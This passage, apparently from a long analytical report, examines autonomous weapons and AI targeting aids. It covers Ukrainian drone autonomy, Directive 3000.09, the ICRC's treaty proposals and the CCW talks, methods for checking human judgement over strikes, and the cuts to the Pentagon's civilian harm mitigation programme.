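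Simply telling such crews to hesitate would be poor advice, because a real missile would have killed them while they waited. Most of the useful judgement had to come earlier, from the people who set the classification criteria, planned the aircraft's routes and sent the battery into action without its radios.

### What drones in Ukraine do on their own

In Ukraine, autonomy has spread mainly because of jamming. A pilot steering a small attack drone by video often loses the signal in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and software tracks it and flies the drone into it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Other software helps drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing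 the ground below with stored images.

In both cases a person has chosen the target, so the ICRC excludes from its definition weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already picked. The pilot judges seconds before impact rather than hours. That judgement can still go out of date, for instance if a farmer walks up to the marked vehicle after the link is lost, but the pilot has far less to predict than the commander with the lorry-hunting drone.

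Coordination has also become partly automatic. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using small groups of drones. The drones used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate with one another on when each should strike. Soldiers still chose the target area and authorised the attack.

Drones that pick their own targets are harder to document. The maker of a Ukrainian drone called Saker Scout told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone had already attacked on its own on a small scale, but outsiders could not confirm this. Most detailed public accounts date from 2023 to 2025, and designs in Ukraine change within months, so these accounts may not reflect practice at the end of 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes the director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots as saying in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology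 was "being deployed on the battlefield", but in that statement she did not specify which weapons or where. The most cautious reading is that software routinely completes attacks that Ukrainian operators have begun, and that how often it also begins them is unclear.

### Arguments about delegation

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't feel fear or anger, and it doesn't have to shoot first to save itself. His argument finds some support in Afghanistan, where troops at checkpoints and in convoys harmed many civilians while trying to judge whether someone was a threat. A robot could wait until someone fired at it, so it would not kill a driver who had only misread a hand signal.

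But a remotely controlled robot could wait too, with a person still deciding whether to fire. The driver is protected because no frightened soldier is present, which doesn't require removing human judgement. Arkin's point supports full autonomy mainly where the radio link will fail or where no person could react in time, as in missile defence. Physical safety also doesn't guarantee restraint, since the drone crew at Uruzgan was safe in Nevada.

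A machine that does the same thing every time is easier to test than a tired platoon, but it also repeats its mistake wherever forces use the same software. Soldiers' mistakes tend to vary from day to day.

The main practical objection concerns people who may be trying to surrender. The ICRC points out that no gesture has an agreed meaning. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier may wave, crawl or lie still. The legal meaning of an act can also depend on its purpose. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them for the enemy can lose that protection during the theft.

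A drone operator can't see a thief's motive any more than an autonomous weapon can. Artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, but whoever orders the shelling has chosen a place and a time, and can stop when an observer sees people raise their hands. An autonomous weapon may search for individuals for hours with nobody watching. The ICRC adds that if a force used many such weapons at once, and none could recognise the wounded or surrendering, it might in effect be ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

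Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader whose men fired on the wrong location, makes a related argument from experience. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. But a child crouching at the roadside in a ruined street might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks AI "structurally cannot" replace the soldier who has to tell which. He concedes that software flagging contradictions might have prevented his own mistake. "Structurally" seems too strong, because AI systems have improved quickly at interpreting scenes, and whether they can interpret this one has to be settled by testing. The relevant error rate is the one in real streets, however, and realistic tests of surrender under fire would be very hard to run.

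Better test results would weaken the practical objection to autonomous weapons, but some critics would object even if the machine passed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines lack both morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person must make the decision to kill and bear its moral weight.

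Heyns's view faces a difficulty if requiring a human decision means giving up a machine's greater accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in a certain kind of operation and machines would kill five. Someone who holds Heyns's view has to accept the five extra deaths or show that people assisted by machines could do as well as machines alone. They can often show this, but perhaps not always. Defenders of delegation still lack the error rates needed to make this comparison with real numbers.

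The ICRC insists that a person always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and remains accountable for it. That is true in law, though a commander who relied on honestly reported but misleading test results would have the same defence as one who relied on a bad intelligence report.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on these weapons. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

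US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement differs from control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike the machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. A commander who has studied the target area, narrowed the target profile and limited the mission to an hour may exercise a good deal, even though the drone then attacks without further human input. The distinction is sensible, but an outsider has almost no way to measure whether the level of judgement was "appropriate".

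The directive's more specific requirements are easier to check. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Some supervised defences against missile attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and under the law of war. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

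A weapon that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and it does not need the senior review. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew expects nothing else to be in its view, so its classification depends on a prediction about its surroundings. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people disagree about what they cover. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

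On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that same month, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He asked, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire. As of early December, no new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text appears to remain the official policy, although the Pentagon could have changed its practice without announcing it.

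### The ICRC's limits and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any that target people directly, and restrict all others. The ICRC had already proposed much the same limits by 2022.

| Issue | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| People as targets | No ban; senior review normally required | Banned |
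| Objects as targets | No fixed list | Only military objectives by nature |
| Area and time | Must match the commander's intentions | Strict limits, also on the number of strikes |
| Civilians present | No general exclusion | Use only where there are none |
| Stopping the weapon | Must stop or ask if it cannot keep within its limits | Supervisor must be able to intervene, or the weapon must disable itself |
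| Legal force | Internal policy that the government can change | Binding on states that join |

In the lorry example, the ICRC's rules would probably prohibit the mission because civilians are driving through the area, even though a purpose-built launcher may be a military objective by nature. The directive would leave the question to the commander's judgement and the law of war. The ICRC's stricter approach would prevent some wrong attacks without depending on anyone to estimate n and e correctly. It would also prevent some correct attacks, and the group's next rockets might then kill people at the airfield. The ICRC also says that the precautions rule may already oblige a commander to choose a different weapon if a person watching the target could feasibly spare civilians.

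Governments have discussed such limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that takes decisions by consensus. By August 2026, an expert group had a draft requiring human judgement, realistic testing and predictable effects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but regretted that it did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. In September the group adopted a report that Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty organisation Lex International, calls heavily watered down.

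The members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold reports that on the last night the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

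The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate. In 2027 and 2028, the expert group is to draft an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. According to JURIST, the Swiss diplomat who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are defensible, because the group must now produce a text but any member can block it.

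Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, which they banned in a separate treaty in 1997 after the CCW had only restricted them. Neither the United States nor Russia joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they want mines for their defence.

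## Checking whether human judgement is being exercised

A log entry that reads "approved" looks the same whether an officer studied the target for an hour or pressed a key out of habit. An outsider has to know which checks the target went through, and how often those checks stop a bad target, to tell the difference.

CNA (2024), an American research organisation, analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and found four general types of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce the harm. No single check detects all four, so a careful force uses several checks.

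### Checks before an attack

In independent re-verification, a second analyst works out from recent evidence what a target is. This is the check most likely to catch an outdated record like the one for the school at Minab, provided the second analyst doesn't start from the old label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 targets are misidentified. If analysts who see only the coordinates and new images catch 80 per cent of the errors, 10 remain. If they are biased by the old label and catch only 30 per cent, 35 remain. Checking all 1,000 targets at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or about two days for twenty analysts on 12-hour shifts.

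The evidence for re-verification comes mainly from accidents. At Kunduz, for instance, a second sensor reading pointed to the right building, but the crew distrusted the reading. No force seems to have published a trial comparing re-verified targets with others.

A red team is a person or group assigned to argue against the target. It can catch an assumption that everyone else shares. People shared such an assumption at Deir ez-Zor, and nobody was assigned to challenge it. A red team might spend a day on a planned target, but for a lorry on a screen, one person could take a minute to state the best innocent explanation.

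How much an objection should count depends on how selective the red team is. If the team objected to every target, its objections would not help the commander tell wrong targets from right ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of targets are wrong, and that the team objects to 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that a target is wrong from 5 to about 14 per cent, and the lack of one lowers it to under 1 per cent. Staff must also do more work on 285 good targets in every 1,000. Nobody seems to have published such figures for a real red team, so the case for red teams rests mostly on the opinions of people who have worked with them.

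Legal review catches a different kind of mistake, such as a file that calls a police station a target without explaining why the police there count as fighters. A review takes minutes by telephone, or days for a complex target. The lawyer can also ask for newer intelligence, but will rarely spot a false fact in a file that looks complete. The success of legal review is hard to measure because a good objection may prevent the strike, leaving nothing to investigate. Recording how often lawyers ask for more intelligence, and how often they get it, would help. Lawyers also need enough independence to give unwelcome advice, which is why critics worry about Defense Secretary Hegseth's dismissal of the military's top lawyers.

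A display that shows the age of each source and any disagreement between analysts adds only seconds. It could have shown the ground controller at Uruzgan the analysts' original report of a child, which the drone crew softened. But people ignore warnings that appear too often. If 600 of 1,000 records carry an age warning, the warning hardly helps an officer decide which to question. CNN's account of Minab suggests that senior officers had such warnings and approved the targets anyway. A stricter system would block approval of an old record until someone entered a new observation, but that takes as long as re-verifying the record. Whether such displays help officers reject wrong targets remains largely untested.

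Limits on approvals per reviewer guard against haste and fatigue. In American medical laboratories, for example, nobody may screen more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. No armed force appears to have published or tested a similar limit for targets. The drawback is that any targets above the limit must wait. A force could get round the limit by adding untrained reviewers, so it would also need a standard for who may review.

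Officers can also write down their reasons before they approve a target: what it is, the strongest evidence against it, and what would have changed their mind. This takes perhaps five minutes and can expose a gap, such as nobody having seen soldiers there for years. It also helps later reviewers, who should be suspicious if 200 approvals have the same wording. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without a record of whether AI was used, nobody can examine how an officer used its advice.

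### Investigation after the strike

An investigation after an attack comes too late for the victims, but it can find errors that everyone missed. The staff also learns from it whether its earlier checks work. An investigation can take months without delaying the attack. In his 2013 review for the U.S. Department of Defense, Larry Lewis found that tracking civilian casualties in Afghanistan had helped commanders understand and address the causes. The tracking required reporting procedures and a dedicated staff.

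Current practice falls well short of that. The Intercept reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, that he was aware of one active civilian casualty investigation. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents there. When Airwars tried to send Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties in Venezuela, it learned that the command had no way to receive it.

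Investigators can examine procedure as well as outcomes. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, has opened a review of whether forces in Southern Command's area followed all six phases of the targeting cycle. The review could find skipped steps, but a completed step is weak evidence that anyone thought carefully about it.

### Tighter rules in Afghanistan

Afghanistan offers the best evidence that restraint can protect civilians without endangering troops, although that evidence concerns a package of measures. The coalition's first attempts, approval rules in 2005 and a tactical directive in 2007 that commanders rewrote in 2008, did not stop the incidents that killed many civilians. After the air attack in Farah province in May 2009, commanders changed procedures and training and kept stressing the need to avoid civilian casualties. Civilian casualties caused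 by the coalition then fell, as did the average number per air strike incident, and Lewis saw no sign that the mission or the troops' safety had suffered.

Lewis found that directives worked better when they addressed the factors that were causing the casualties, and that some directives inadvertently took away non-lethal options. Before 2009, legal advisers often covered casualty reduction by briefing troops on the law and the rules of engagement. Some units reported that this did not adequately prepare them to reduce casualties below what the law required.

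The comparison has a poor baseline because reliable casualty counts began only in 2009. Coalition deaths also reached their wartime peak in 2010, when many more troops were fighting in contested districts, so Lewis's finding about friendly losses depends on separating the effect of the rules from the effect of heavier fighting. The finding is good evidence against the claim that restraint necessarily leads to more soldiers' deaths, but it can't show that no soldier died because of restraint.

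### When delay costs lives

Critics of more checks can fairly answer that people also die while staff are checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff have identified a target as a rocket launcher. If they are right, it has a 10 per cent chance of firing in the next hour, which would kill three people. If they are wrong, a strike would kill ten civilians. A one-hour check would catch 80 per cent of misidentifications. If the chance of a mistake is 8 per cent, the check prevents 0.64 deaths on average (0.08 × 0.8 × 10) and the delay allows 0.28 (0.92 × 0.1 × 3). If the chance is 2 per cent, the figures are 0.16 and 0.29. They are equal when the chance of a mistake is about 3.6 per cent.

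So the objection is strong for a well-identified launcher that is about to fire, but much weaker for a building that planners have had on file for years, because they can do most of the checking before the war begins.

In the Lieber Institute article *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, Army trainers in Germany raise a related worry about the 2022 American plan of that name. They expect most of the plan to be extremely beneficial, but they fear that its parts on misidentification and on applying the guidance to every kind of operation will reinforce a "COIN hangover". Forces in counter-insurgency (COIN) often tried to prevent civilian harm altogether, and they may carry that habit into a large war where they can perhaps only reduce it. This is a reason to adapt the checks to the threat, and the plan's drafters said commanders could scale them to the mission.

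### Measuring judgement

Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure, but it can only show that a review was inadequate. If opening and comparing two images takes at least four minutes, a 20-second approval cannot have included that step. A 15-minute approval may have included it, or the reviewer may have spent the time on something else. Averages can also hide rushed reviews, since nine approvals of 20 seconds and one of 27 minutes average three minutes. It is more informative to record which evidence the reviewer opened, and whether houses in towns get more time than tanks in open desert.

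A rejection rate is harder to interpret. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject only 2 per cent. If commanders demand a higher rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

Planted errors are more useful because the testers know the right answers. In an exercise, testers mix false targets, such as a college labelled as a barracks, with genuine ones. In this invented example, two reviewers each judge 60 planted errors and 540 good targets:

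| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected | 54 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Good targets rejected | 6 of 540 | 54 of 540 |
| Overall rejection rate | 10% | 10% |

Reviewers A and B reject the same share of targets overall, but only A can tell good targets from bad. B rejects a tenth of the good targets and a tenth of the bad ones, which is no better than rejecting targets at random.

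Reviewers who reject all 60 planted errors in a test could still approve about 5 per cent of wrong targets in general, because reviewers with that approval rate would reject all 60 about once in 22 attempts. If the software then nominated 100 wrong targets during a campaign, they could approve about five. With only ten planted errors, a perfect score would be compatible with an approval rate of about 26 per cent.

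The test also has to resemble real work. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An exercise full of planted errors will make reviewers look better than they are. Airports deal with this problem by occasionally inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. An armed force that did the same with live target lists would need a completely reliable way to remove the false targets, since missing one could lead to a real attack. Exercises are safer, although reviewers know they are being watched.

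### The American plan and its reduction

In August 2022 the United States tried to make several of these checks permanent by adopting the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which has 11 objectives and 133 actions. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, points out that Congress had already required a policy on civilian casualties during President Trump's first term.

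Under the plan, each major command would have a Civilian Environment Team, which would eventually include an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. These teams would tell planners who lived near a target and, for example, who would lose their water supply if a power station failed. Separate red teams would challenge identifications throughout the targeting cycle. The plan also told intelligence officials to add information about civilian life to the national target databases, which might have helped at Minab.

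Rose and Allam report that some of the staff, once hired, acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, but they could not stop one. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Daily Herald that the staff advised commanders on risk but had no part in the decision and did no legal review.

Progress on the plan was uneven before it was cut. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, which held its first course in autumn 2023. But the steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for each action. Users who tested the new casualty database found it unusable. The Joint Staff also never standardised the level of confidence in intelligence needed to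 establish positive identification, though it replied that the plan had not required this.

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping one small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. According to Rose and Allam, nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and the commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three. CENTCOM warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials nonetheless told employees in March that their offices would close. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. The staff shrank from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red team instructors, although Hegseth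 had not announced a formal decision.

Officials have given several reasons. According to current and former officials, Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He also publicly promised an end to "overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee in May 2026 that some of the disruption came from reorganisation.

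Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that it seemed the programme was "being gutted". The inspector general rejected Colby's argument because the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy. Just Security argues that the Pentagon is violating both its own policy and federal law. Bryant called even the inspector general's report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

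Redundancy is a poor reason to cut people whose job was to bring in new evidence about civilians or to argue against the target, though it would be a good reason to cut a team that reread the same target files as everyone else. CENTCOM's support is also some evidence that these staff were useful, because a command that wants to strike effectively has little reason to defend staff who only get in its way.

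Still, nobody knows how many lives the programme saved. In 2024 congressional auditors recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and measure the plan's effect, and the department declined. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, ProPublica's Hannah Allam reports that current and former officials told her the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Their opinion is informed, but they may have worked on the programme. One serving official was more doubtful and told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

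A partial revival is possible. In April 2026 Colby proposed a programme of 70 full-time staff, with people in every regional command and the Center under the Joint Staff. The Pentagon was still exploring this in late August, according to WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, though it had co-founded the group that met. As of early December, no final decision on Colby's proposal seems to be public.

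Software now does some of the work. In an Army exercise, the Center's AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97 per cent. That could largely answer the objection about delay, but the published figure measures only speed and doesn't show how many civilians the assessments missed.

### The September hearing and proposals for decision support

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting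 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). No witness represented the Pentagon or its software suppliers, which hold most of the figures that could test the warning. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only recommends targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending it to such software. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and operators to review every such target carefully at each stage. They also want logs that people can read and audit, and a legal review of the software itself as a "means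 or method of warfare".

The logs would probably help most, because investigators could use them to check the other requirements. A requirement to act "carefully" is hard to enforce without measurements such as planted errors. Naming an accountable officer could be unfair if that officer had no power to slow the work down, since they would answer for mistakes they had no time to find.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules and safeguards. The moratorium would stop an army from attacking people because of a machine's rating. Its effect on software that sorts a list analysts have already compiled is less clear, and returning to manual work would not correct an outdated database entry. Governments could meet the group's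 other demand, for transparency about the role of AI in the use of force, sooner because they would not first have to agree on new rules.
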